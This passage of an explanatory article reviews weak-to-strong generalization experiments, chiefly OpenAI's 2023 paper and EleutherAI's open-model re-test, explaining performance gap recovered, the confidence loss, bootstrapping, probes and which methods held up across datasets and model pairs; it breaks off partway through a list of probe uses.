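# Re-testing weak-to-strong training methods across datasets and model pairs

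## The weak-to-strong experiment and what a re-test varies

Weak-to-strong training teaches a large language model a task using labels from a smaller, less accurate model. The larger model often ends up more accurate than the one that labelled its data, and since 2023 researchers have proposed many changes to the training meant to widen that margin. Researchers usually test their proposals on datasets and models they chose themselves. A re-test runs the published method on other datasets, on other models or with another training recipe to see whether the improvement holds.

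### Why a small model stands in for people

The experiment comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which also describes the problem that motivated it. Developers steer today's models largely by having people rate outputs and then reinforcing the ones they rated highly. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, its human supervisors may not know whether the code is safe to run. They are then weaker supervisors of a stronger student, and their ratings will contain mistakes.

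Nobody can score that case directly, because nobody has the right answers to tasks beyond human evaluation. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system, on tasks for which researchers already have the answers. The experiments are quick because they need no human raters and can use any two models of unequal ability. This setup is still in use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that search for better weak-to-strong methods by themselves.

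A large model might do more than imitate its weak labels. It has already learned a great deal about science questions or sentiment from pretraining on text, so the labels may only have to indicate which task to perform. This also limits the analogy to humans supervising superhuman models, because simple science questions very likely appear in the pretraining data in some form, while superhuman knowledge would not. Future models may also be far better at reproducing human mistakes than current models are at reproducing a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list both differences and think both could make their results too optimistic.

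### Three models and four sets of data

In the commonest version the task is a yes/no question, for instance whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Burns and colleagues converted 22 public language datasets to this form and balanced the test sets so that guessing scores 50%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, lists four portions of data:

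- The weak training set has true labels. Researchers train the small model on it, and the result is the weak supervisor.
- The student training set has only the supervisor's predictions as labels. The large model trained on these is the strong student.
- The validation set also has the supervisor's predictions, and researchers use it to decide when the student should stop training.
- The test set has true labels and serves to score every model.

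The third model, the strong ceiling, is another copy of the large model trained on true labels. Its performance estimates how well the large model can do the task with correct supervision.

The supervisor has to label examples it did not train on, because a model makes unusually few errors on its own training data and those labels would be more accurate than real weak supervision. Burns and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half, keeping questions about the same passage in the same half. Results can also be misleading if researchers change the method after seeing its test score and then test again, because they are then using the test set as a second validation set. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's agents, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede that their own experiment has this problem, since the agents could submit predictions for scoring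 as often as they liked.

### Performance gap recovered

Researchers usually condense the three test scores into one number, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If a supervisor has 70% accuracy, its student 76% and the ceiling 82%, the student has gained 6 of a possible 12 points, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student matches its supervisor, 1 means it is as good as if it had trained on true labels, and a negative PGR means it is worse than its supervisor.

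The ratio puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it also divides every error in the scores by the gap, so small gaps make PGR less reliable. Over the 12-point gap above, one point of student accuracy moves PGR by about 0.08. Over a 4-point gap, with the supervisor at 78% and the ceiling at 82%, the same point moves it by 0.25. Errors in the supervisor and ceiling scores also matter. If the student scores 80% and the ceiling is measured at 81% instead of 82%, PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.67 although the student has not changed. Errors of this size are common. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, though some of that error cancels because all three models answer the same questions.

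In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a Qwen student with 7.7 billion parameters learned a text classification task from a smaller Pythia supervisor and reached an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, which corresponds to a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. Those figures imply a gap of about 21 points. Even with a gap that wide, the uncertainty in PGR is almost five times the uncertainty in accuracy. With a 4-point gap, the same ± 0.009 in accuracy would have become ± 0.23 in PGR.

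PGR is meaningless when there is no gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect. The gap can also be negative, because large models sometimes train badly even on true labels. With a supervisor at 84%, a ceiling at 82% and a student at 80%, the formula gives a PGR of 2, which looks excellent even though the student is the worst of the three models. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

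Narrow gaps also distort PGR averages over many datasets. Suppose a student gains 6 points over a 12-point gap on one dataset and loses 3 points over a 1-point gap on another. The two PGRs are 0.5 and −3, and their mean is −1.25, which suggests a large overall loss. Dividing the average gain by the average gap instead gives 0.23. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses a closely related ratio in a different experiment, averages this second way because single PGR values were noisy and sometimes enormous. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports plain test accuracy in its main text instead. A PGR is hard to judge without the three scores used to compute it, and one from a narrow gap deserves little weight on its own.

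### What happens during training

Training lowers a loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the labels. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy. If the probability of "yes" is *y* in the label and *p* in the model's prediction, the loss is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is smallest when *p* equals *y*. In most weak-to-strong experiments, *y* is a soft label, meaning the supervisor's probability, such as 0.8, rather than a flat yes or no. Naive finetuning, which trains on the weak labels with cross-entropy and nothing added, is the baseline that every proposed method must beat.

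Now suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the true answer is "no". A student that also gives "yes" 0.8 has a loss of 0.50 on this example. A student that correctly favours "no" and gives "yes" only 0.2 has a loss of 1.33, so training favours copying the mistake. A student that reached the lowest possible loss on every example would duplicate its supervisor, errors included, and have a PGR of 0. As EleutherAI points out, the student's advantage over its supervisor therefore depends on not fitting the labels too well.

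Overfitting usually means memorising training examples, but here it also covers a student learning its supervisor's habits of error and repeating them on questions it has never seen. This can start within a single epoch, which is one pass through the data. On OpenAI's task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, Burns and colleagues saw the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors rise and then fall within that first pass. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of two simple neural networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected wrong labels early on, but further training could then make it worse.

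How fast this happens depends on how easy the errors are to copy. In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every prompt, and average PGR under naive finetuning dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. When they instead flipped labels at random, leaving no pattern to learn, students became substantially more accurate than their labels. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students, and a re-test that changes the supervisor changes the kind of error as well as the amount.

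The usual defence is early stopping, in which researchers check the student on the validation set during training and keep the version with the best score. But the validation labels also come from the supervisor, so this check favours students that agree with the supervisor. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that stopping by true labels would have raised PGR by about 10 percentage points over stopping by weak ones. They call that cheating, since a real supervisor would have no true labels. If a comparison uses true labels to stop training for one method and weak labels for the baseline, it could show a sizeable gain that has nothing to do with the method.

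Results also vary by chance. A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added weights, so changing only the seed produces a different model. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, finetuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 points on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 2.83 on WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) and 12.21 on MultiRC (reading comprehension). One failed run in five would produce a spread about as large as the last figure. All three datasets are among OpenAI's 22. Over a 4-point gap, a student with the WiC spread could easily land 0.7 of PGR away from its own average. RoBERTa-large is older and much smaller than most strong students,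 so these numbers are not suitable as error bars for them, but they show that a single run can establish little on some datasets. The readme file for the code of OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* says that the code gives results similar to the paper's "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds", though it doesn't recommend error bars.

### What a re-test can change

A setup consists of one dataset, one pair of models and one training recipe. Published experiments already differ in all three, and in how they measure results.

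| What changes | Examples from published experiments |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Science questions, yes/no questions about a passage, ethical judgements |
| Task type | Classifying statements, choosing a chess move, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer |
| Model family | GPT-4 series (Burns and colleagues); Qwen supervisor and Llama student (EleutherAI) |
| Size gap | Models spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute (Burns and colleagues); 0.5 billion against 8 billion parameters (EleutherAI) |
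| Training recipe | Two epochs on language tasks (Burns and colleagues); three epochs that update only a small set of added weights (EleutherAI) |
| Metric | Accuracy; ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true example above a random false one |

These details can change the result. Among OpenAI's models, larger students had a higher PGR on language tasks but a lower one on chess. Theoretical work also suggests that the details matter. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that existing explanations typically need some asymmetry between supervisor and student: the student has more capacity, its training constrains its weights differently, or it stops training before it has learned the supervisor's errors. A new model pair or a longer training run can unintentionally change any of these.

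A re-test can end in three ways. The gain may hold, meaning the method beats naive finetuning in the new setup by more than the results vary between seeds and datasets. The difference may be smaller than that variation, which is weaker evidence against the method than it sounds, because a re-test with one seed and a handful of datasets would miss a real but modest gain. Or the gain may reverse, meaning the method does worse than naive finetuning.

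*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) re-tested OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss, an added term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the weak label. On BoolQ with a GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss had a PGR of −0.11, while naive finetuning had a positive PGR. On the same dataset with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor, the confidence loss had a PGR of 0.33. Testing only one of the two supervisors would have given a misleading impression of the method.

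### The basic effect and the claimed improvements

The basic effect is that students beat their supervisors under naive finetuning. Burns and colleagues saw it in virtually every setting they tried, and EleutherAI saw it on all 21 datasets where it could be measured. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports students outperforming their supervisors across its datasets, though still below the ceiling.

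The effect has limits, mostly where the supervisor learned from one kind of data and labelled another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of damage. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that the effect can fail even with unlimited data if a minority group makes up different shares of the two models' training data. When both models learn from similar data, though, the basic effect is among the best-replicated results in this field.

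OpenAI's researchers wrote at the outset that none of their methods for improving on naive training worked consistently in all settings, and EleutherAI found no change to the training that consistently helped. Consistent improvements are hard to show partly because they are measured against the naive student, which has already closed some of the gap. Over a 12-point gap, a method that raises PGR from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.6 points of accuracy, or six more correct answers in a thousand.

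## The original OpenAI proposals and where they already failed

Burns and colleagues introduced the experiment in a December 2023 paper, which also made the first proposals for widening the student's lead over its weak supervisor. They tried more than a dozen changes to naive finetuning on three families of tasks. Three changes gave clear gains, each in a different family, and most of the others did not help.

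The main experiments used pretrained base models. They share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differ in size, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a smaller model of the same kind as GPT-4, not the public GPT-2. The paper reports PGR as a percentage, so 100% corresponds to a PGR of 1.

### Three families of tasks

The 22 language datasets cover ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects. A multiple-choice question becomes several yes/no items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer. To get a yes/no prediction from a model that normally writes text, OpenAI replaced its last layer with a small two-output classifier. Of the tasks tested, naive finetuning worked best on these datasets. Median PGR was above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than a very weak supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest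 students.

The chess puzzles come from Lichess. The model reads the moves that led to a position and writes the best next move. The supervisor's label is a single move with no probability attached. The researchers used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for testing. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small.

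Burns and colleagues found that finetuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor sometimes lowered a large model's score on chess puzzles. The larger models could already solve many puzzles before finetuning, because GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. PGR doesn't show a drop below the model's original score, because it measures progress from the supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor solves 10% of puzzles, the large model solves 40% before finetuning and 30% after, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is then a respectable 29%, although the large model solves a quarter fewer puzzles than it did before finetuning.

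The last family is reward modelling. A reward model scores chatbot replies, and the difference between two replies' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the second. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The data came from OpenAI's own training of ChatGPT. Naive finetuning usually had a PGR of only about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Reward modelling is the closest of the three families to how developers align models, so its low PGR deserves more weight than an average across the families would give it.

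A side experiment with images gave more encouraging results. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for two stronger models that had learned from images without any labels. The researchers kept the stronger models fixed and trained only a probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGR is 58% for the smaller student and 42% for the larger, even though the larger was more accurate.

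### The auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning penalises the student for disagreeing with its supervisor, even where the student is right. The confidence loss adds a second term, which penalises the student for departing from its own current answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(*f*, *w*) + α · CE(*f*, *h*)

Here *f* is the student's probability of "yes", *w* is the supervisor's, and CE is cross-entropy. The student's hardened prediction, *h*, is its probability rounded to 0 or 1. α is the weight on the second term, and α = 0 gives naive finetuning.

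The two terms combine into one. In the cross-entropy formula the label only ever multiplies a logarithm, so the weighted sum of two cross-entropies equals a single cross-entropy against the weighted average of the two labels:

L = CE(*f*, (1 − α) · *w* + α · *h*)

So the method replaces each weak label with a blend of that label and the student's own rounded answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and α is 0.5. If the student's 0.8 rounds to 1, the new target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Naive finetuning would move the student from 0.8 towards 0.3, changing its answer to "no". The confidence loss moves it only towards 0.65, which is still a "yes". With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.825, so the student's probability for "yes" rises slightly despite the supervisor's label. If the supervisor was right about this example, the confidence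 loss preserves the student's mistake.

At α = 0.5, the target falls on the side of the student's rounded answer unless the weak label is exactly 0 or 1, so the student's answers need to be reasonably good before α gets that high. Burns and colleagues start α at 0 and raise it steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This gradual increase presumably lets the student learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers count for much.

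Rounding at a fixed 0.5 would let a student that leaned towards "yes" on every example reinforce its own bias. The researchers instead set the threshold separately for each batch, the group of 32 examples the model processes at one step, so that exactly half of the predictions round to 1. A student probability of 0.8 can therefore round to 0 if the rest of the batch scores higher, and the target in the example above would then be 0.15.

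This threshold assumes that about half of the true answers are "yes", which holds only because the researchers balanced their datasets. The adjustment made little difference for most datasets and model pairs but helped a great deal in a few. The researchers also found that confidence losses did badly on highly unbalanced data or without the adjustment. A re-test that omits the adjustment, or keeps the half-and-half split on unbalanced data, tests a somewhat different method.

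### Where the confidence loss helped

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR across the 22 datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap. In a talk a few days before the release, Burns said the supervisor had roughly 60% accuracy and the student over 80%. OpenAI's announcement said the resulting model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks.

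The size of the gain depends on the baseline. According to the paper's introduction, naive finetuning of GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the gap, which would make the improvement about 30 points instead of 55. The two baselines probably refer to different small supervisors. Either gain is far larger than noise in a median over 22 datasets could plausibly explain.

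The gain from the confidence loss also came from larger students. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It had little effect or did some harm when the two models were close in size, and also on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. Burns said in his talk that about three quarters of the language tasks improved a lot, which leaves five or six of the 22 without a large improvement. EleutherAI, which worked with much smaller models, later found only weak evidence of a gain across 21 datasets.

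This pattern is unsurprising given the formula, because the added term reinforces the student's own predictions. This helps when the student is much more capable than its supervisor. If the two are about equally capable, the student is wrong about as often as it is right when they disagree.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the confidence loss worked for the reason they intended. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors less often, mostly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, these students matched the true labels more often than the weak labels they had trained on. They also overfitted less. For large gaps between the models, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points under naive finetuning, but only by about 5 points under the confidence loss. These results support the method better than the headline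 score alone, because they link the gain to the problem the method was designed to fix.

The gain from the confidence loss mostly disappeared when the supervisor's answers were trivial to copy. When every prompt contained the supervisor's answer, average PGR with the confidence loss was 4.6%, with an uncertainty of 10.8 points, compared with roughly 80% on the original tasks. The confidence loss still helped on several datasets, but this experiment is the more relevant test for future models that copy human mistakes well.

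On reward modelling the method failed. OpenAI's announcement says that it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

### Bootstrapping on chess

Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the final student. Alignment researchers had discussed the idea for years as a way to supervise superhuman systems. People would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align the next.

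Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, with two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student and 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy levelled off under naive finetuning as students grew much larger than their supervisors, but it kept rising with bootstrapping, and the largest students gained most.

Several small steps can work better than one large jump, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and models of the next three sizes would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on true labels. If a single jump to the largest model has a PGR of 5%, that model solves 23%. If each small step instead has a PGR of 40%, the first intermediate model solves 28%, the second about 41%, and the largest about 56%.

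The same arithmetic can also favour direct training. If the large jump has a PGR of 50% and each small step only 20%, the direct student solves 50% of the puzzles and the bootstrapped one 41%. On the language tasks, PGR tended to be higher for larger students, and bootstrapping brought only small improvements in preliminary experiments. It brought none on reward modelling. The researchers attribute the different results to this difference in how PGR changes with the size gap. Their explanation fits the results, but they came up with it afterwards and ran the full bootstrapping experiment only on chess.

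The explanation suggests that intermediate models may help if naive PGR falls as the gap between the weak and strong models widens, which researchers can check before they try bootstrapping. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* later ran bootstrapping as a baseline with a single intermediate model, on images and text instead of chess.

### Generative finetuning for reward models

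Generative finetuning, the only method that clearly helped on reward modelling, changes the student before it sees any weak labels. A newly pretrained model may be poor at telling good chatbot replies from bad ones, so Burns and colleagues first trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without using people's preferences between replies. They included even the replies that people had ranked worst, so this step should not reveal the preferences.

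It can still leak information, because people or stronger models wrote some of the replies and the student could learn things from them that a real weak supervisor could not have provided. The paper acknowledges this and suggests collecting replies only from weaker models, but leaves that to future work.

Generative finetuning also improves models that then train on true labels, so it raises the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy. The researchers therefore recomputed the ceiling with the same extra step, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. Keeping the old ceiling would have inflated the result. For example, if the supervisor's accuracy is 62%, the student improves from 63% to 65%, and the ceiling rises from 70% to 72%, then PGR rises from 12.5% to 30%, but it would appear to reach 37.5% against the old ceiling. The gain also held when the supervisors were given the extra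 step.

When the researchers also used true labels, which a real supervisor would not have, to decide when to stop training, PGR reached about 30% to 40%, close to the results on language and chess. Without those labels, generative finetuning raised PGR on reward modelling to perhaps 20% or 30%, so most of the gap remained. They thought generative finetuning could apply to every setting but reported results only for reward modelling.

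### What the probes found

In another set of experiments, the researchers fitted linear probes to the student's final activations to test how much information it already represents in an easily readable form. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, so it can only pick up information in that form.

On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Finetuning the model on weak labels first and then fitting a probe with true labels gave 78%. That closes 6 of the 10 points between the probe and full finetuning, and is noticeably better than the naive student's own answers. Training on weak labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the student's activations, even where its output was wrong.

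This is a finding about the model but not yet a training method, because the final probe needs true labels. The paper suggests finetuning on weak labels first and then looking for a way to train the probe without true ones.

Burns and colleagues also ran the whole weak-to-strong experiment with probes in place of finetuning, which was much faster and showed similar broad trends. They first saw positive results for the confidence loss and bootstrapping with probes, and both methods later worked under finetuning in at least one task family. Two simpler confidence losses also looked helpful with probes but generally did worse than the main one under finetuning, so even within a single project, good results with probes only partly predicted results with finetuning.

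### The methods that failed or helped only in places

Papers often leave out what did not work, but Burns and colleagues give a long list of failed attempts in an appendix. The list saves later researchers some effort and shows how many attempts the successes took.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholding | Trains only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor is most confident | Helped when labels were about 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80% |
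| Simpler confidence losses | Reward any prediction far from 0.5 | Helped with probes; generally weaker than the main confidence loss under finetuning |
| Product loss | Multiplies the two models' probabilities to make a new target | Beat naive finetuning on two language tasks, but did much worse than the main confidence loss |
| LP-FT | Fits a linear probe first, then finetunes every layer | No improvement |
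| Weight decay and dropout | Discourage the model from fitting its labels too closely | No significant improvement |
| LoRA | Restricts finetuning to a small, simple change in each layer's weights | No improvement at any setting tried |
| Data augmentation | Rephrases each input and rewards the student for answering both versions alike | No improvement on a selection of language datasets |
| Noise-robust loss | Replaces cross-entropy with a loss less sensitive to wrong labels | No improvement |
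| Added label noise | Adds random errors to the weak labels | Students copied their supervisors less, but ended up no better |
| Weight averaging | Keeps a running average of the model's weights during training | No improvement |

Confidence thresholding keeps only the labels the supervisor is most confident in, so its results can depend heavily on the supervisor. The supervisors' probabilities were usually well calibrated, so labels given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. Thresholding therefore removes many errors, but it also removes most of the data, and the remaining examples are probably the easy ones.

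In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on true labels and varied only the difficulty of the examples, keeping their number constant. Accuracy generally rose as they allowed harder examples, which suggests that discarding hard examples lowers accuracy. On chess, models trained only on easy puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than models with no finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. The benefit of cleaner data seems to outweigh this harm when labels are 60% accurate, but not when they are 70% to 80% accurate. Two re-tests of thresholding could therefore easily disagree just because their labels differ in accuracy.

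The product loss is closely related to the confidence loss. In the earlier example, the weak label is 0.3 and the student probability is 0.8, so the product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "yes" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "no". Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives "yes" a target of 0.63, close to the 0.65 from the confidence loss. A variant that used the geometric mean, which would give a target of 0.57, had no benefit. The product loss does not need a threshold computed over a whole batch, so the authors thought it might suit tasks where the model writes text. Its positive result rests on two datasets, too few to conclude much about a typical one.

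Many of the other entries try to stop the student from fitting its labels too closely, which the overfitting results suggest should help. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests these methods may have failed because large students in its experiments were already poor at copying their supervisors' errors, leaving little copying to prevent. The methods might help more with a student that copies well.

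Prompting was a more successful alternative. The researchers put five examples with weak labels in the student's prompt instead of training it. On seven language tasks, this worked poorly for small students but matched or beat naive finetuning for the largest ones. Finetuning with the confidence loss was generally better than both. The researchers suspect that prompting especially benefits from tasks the model has already seen in pretraining, so these tests may overstate how well it works.

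Burns and colleagues' experiments were preliminary and did not fully tune each method, so a method that failed here may work with better tuning. Since none of the successful methods works in every setting, they describe these as proofs of concept that they would not recommend using in practice.

### Held-out models and what outsiders could repeat

Trying this many methods risks tuning them to the test set, and the researchers compared students with true labels many times during development. As a safeguard, they held out GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks. According to the appendix, they tuned settings only on smaller models and on eight datasets, which leaves 14 of the 22 untouched.

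This makes the main result for the confidence loss much more credible. The largest gain appeared on the model that the researchers had kept out of development, so they can't have produced it by adjusting the method to that model. The median includes the eight tuning datasets, but they are a minority. In effect, the paper contains a small, successful re-test of the confidence loss on a larger model and new datasets.

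The new model still belonged to the same model family, and the new datasets went through the same conversion and training recipe. The paper describes no held-out tasks for chess or reward modelling. Its opening chart also favours the methods, because it shows only the best one for each type of task: the confidence loss for a language task, bootstrapping for chess and generative finetuning for reward modelling. Someone with a new task would not know in advance which method to use.

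Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments exactly because the models and the ChatGPT preference data are OpenAI's own. The charts also replace the names of the language datasets with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check whether the confidence loss helps on the same datasets as before. Burns and colleagues published code that includes the confidence loss, but they warn that the code is not well tested and that its settings differ from the paper's. Its plotting example uses public models from GPT-2 up to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A re-test with such models has a much narrower size gap than the one between OpenAI's smallest supervisor and GPT-4, and the confidence loss did little at narrow gaps even in OpenAI's own results.

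## EleutherAI's test on 21 language datasets

*Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2024 blog post by Adam Scherlis, Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI's interpretability team, repeated OpenAI's language experiment with models that anyone can download. The researchers re-tested the confidence loss and tried ten other changes to the training, but only the confidence loss showed signs of consistently widening the students' lead over their supervisor.

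### One pair of models and 25 datasets

The weak supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The strong student was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is 16 times larger. The researchers used the 22 datasets from Burns and colleagues and added two more. They also ran SciQ, a set of science questions among the original 22, both with and without a supporting passage, which brought the total to 25.

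On four of the 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had a ROC AUC above 0.999. These were OpenBookQA (another set of science questions) and three parts of ETHICS (a collection of moral judgements). Such scores are surprisingly high for a half-billion-parameter model, and the way the questions were converted may have revealed the answers. The scores left no gap to measure between supervisor and ceiling, so the researchers reported on the other 21 datasets.

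The study covers 21 datasets but only one pair of models, so it can show how much a method's effect varies across tasks but not how the effect would change with a different supervisor. On BoolQ, changing the supervisor has turned the confidence loss's PGR from negative to positive.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* later applied much the same method to 12 pairs, combining four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. Over 15 datasets, supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, students 82.5% and ceilings 86.3%, so students recovered a little under half of the average gap. This shows the basic effect in more models, but it doesn't re-test the confidence loss, because none of the 180 training runs left it out.

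EleutherAI trained every model for three epochs with LoRA, which learns only a small correction to the weights. With a rank of 8, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers used AUC on the weakly labelled validation set to decide when to stop training a student.

EleutherAI also used AUC for the final scores, whereas Burns and colleagues used accuracy. If a student gives every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.6, its AUC is 1, because it ranks every true statement above every false one. But its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, because it answers "yes" to everything. Correcting this bias towards "yes" would greatly improve accuracy without changing AUC. The rounding threshold in the confidence loss counteracts this kind of bias, so some of the method's benefit might not show up in EleutherAI's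 scores.

Unless they specified otherwise, the researchers trained students with the confidence loss, at a weight of α = 0.5, rather than plain cross-entropy. The finding that students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets therefore comes from students trained with the confidence loss. The experiments with relabelling and probes likewise measured what a change adds to the confidence loss, rather than to naive finetuning. If the confidence loss already stops students from copying some mistakes, other methods with the same aim have less left to fix. This probably made little difference here, since the confidence loss had at most a small effect.

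### Training a fresh copy on the student's own labels

The researchers chose several of their changes with Bayesian reasoning in mind. In Bayesian reasoning, belief in a rule depends on how plausible it was beforehand (the prior) and on how well it fits the data. The weak labels fit the rule "answer as the supervisor would" better than the rule "give the true answer". The student can still give answers closer to the truth because pretraining has given the second rule a much higher prior.

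A rough calculation shows how strong that prior would have to be. Suppose the labels are 80% accurate. The copying rule predicts all of them, while a rule that gives the true answer and allows for 20% errors assigns a probability of 0.8 to most labels and 0.2 to the rest. On average, each example multiplies the odds in favour of copying by about 1.65, so a hundred examples multiply them by more than 10²¹. Finetuning is not exactly Bayesian updating, and a student may never find the copying rule if the supervisor's errors are hard to reproduce. Still, the calculation suggests a reason to give the prior more weight than ordinary training does.

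Strong-to-strong training is one way to try this. The trained student relabels its own training set, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model learns from the new labels. If the supervisor's labels were 75% accurate and the student's are 80%, the fresh copy trains on better data. The harm from overfitting is also limited, because even a copy that imitates the new labels perfectly will do no worse than the student that produced them.

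EleutherAI did two rounds, relabelling the data again after the first, but performance didn't consistently improve on the original student's. One possible reason is that the remaining label errors were Llama's own. Burns and colleagues found that large students had trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, but a fresh copy of the same model may reproduce its predecessor's mistakes much more easily.

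More rounds might not help either. The researchers expect that after many rounds the student would settle on whatever rule is most natural to it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task. The method also depends on the student's labels being better than the supervisor's on the training set. The researchers could check this because they had the true answers, but someone supervising a superhuman model could not.

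### Three loss functions

EleutherAI compared plain cross-entropy with three modified losses. For the confidence loss, OpenAI had set the rounding threshold separately for each batch of 32 examples. EleutherAI processed one example at a time, so it used the median of the 32 most recent predictions as the threshold. This differs slightly from the original method because some of those predictions could have been made before the latest weight update.

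The entropy loss leaves out the rounding and blends the weak label with the student's actual probability. This amounts to adding a penalty on the student's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1:

L = (1 − α) · CE(*f*, *w*) + α · H(*f*)

Here *f* is the student's probability of "yes", *w* is the supervisor's and H is entropy. Both losses reward confidence, but they differ on examples the student is unsure about. With the threshold at 0.5, a student probability of 0.55 rounds to 1, and the confidence loss pushes it strongly towards "yes". The entropy penalty hardly moves it, because entropy is almost flat near 0.5. The entropy loss also has no threshold to counteract a student's bias towards one answer.

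The confidence-window loss uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips examples on which the student's confidence exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. If that median corresponds to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the student trains on an example it rates at 0.6 but skips one it rates at 0.9, even if the supervisor disagrees. The supervisor's labels can then change the student's uncertain predictions without overturning its confident ones. OpenAI's confidence thresholding instead kept the examples on which the supervisor was most confident.

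None of the three losses was convincingly better than cross-entropy. The confidence loss came closest, and its results need more scrutiny after the probe experiments.

### Probes as predictors, labellers and filters

For the other changes, the researchers took activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers, before any finetuning, and fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels.

The nearest-neighbour probe finds the 50 training examples with the most similar activations and averages their labels. If 40 of the 50 have the label "yes", the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. An isolated wrong label has little influence because it is averaged with 49 others. The other probe is a logistic regression, a linear probe like OpenAI's, with a penalty on large weights. Averaging over more neighbours in the first probe, or increasing the penalty in the second, makes the probe rely more on the most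 prominent patterns in Llama's activations and less on individual labels.

The hope was that the true answer would be among those prominent patterns. But neighbours can outvote a wrong label only when the errors are scattered. If the supervisor gets a whole group of similar questions wrong, the neighbours have wrong labels too, and the probe reproduces the error.

The researchers used the probes in three ways:

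- **Prediction.** The probe answers the test questions itself, and nobody finetunes a student.
- **Relabelling.** The probe labels the examples it was fitted to, and the student trains on those labels instead of the supervisor's.
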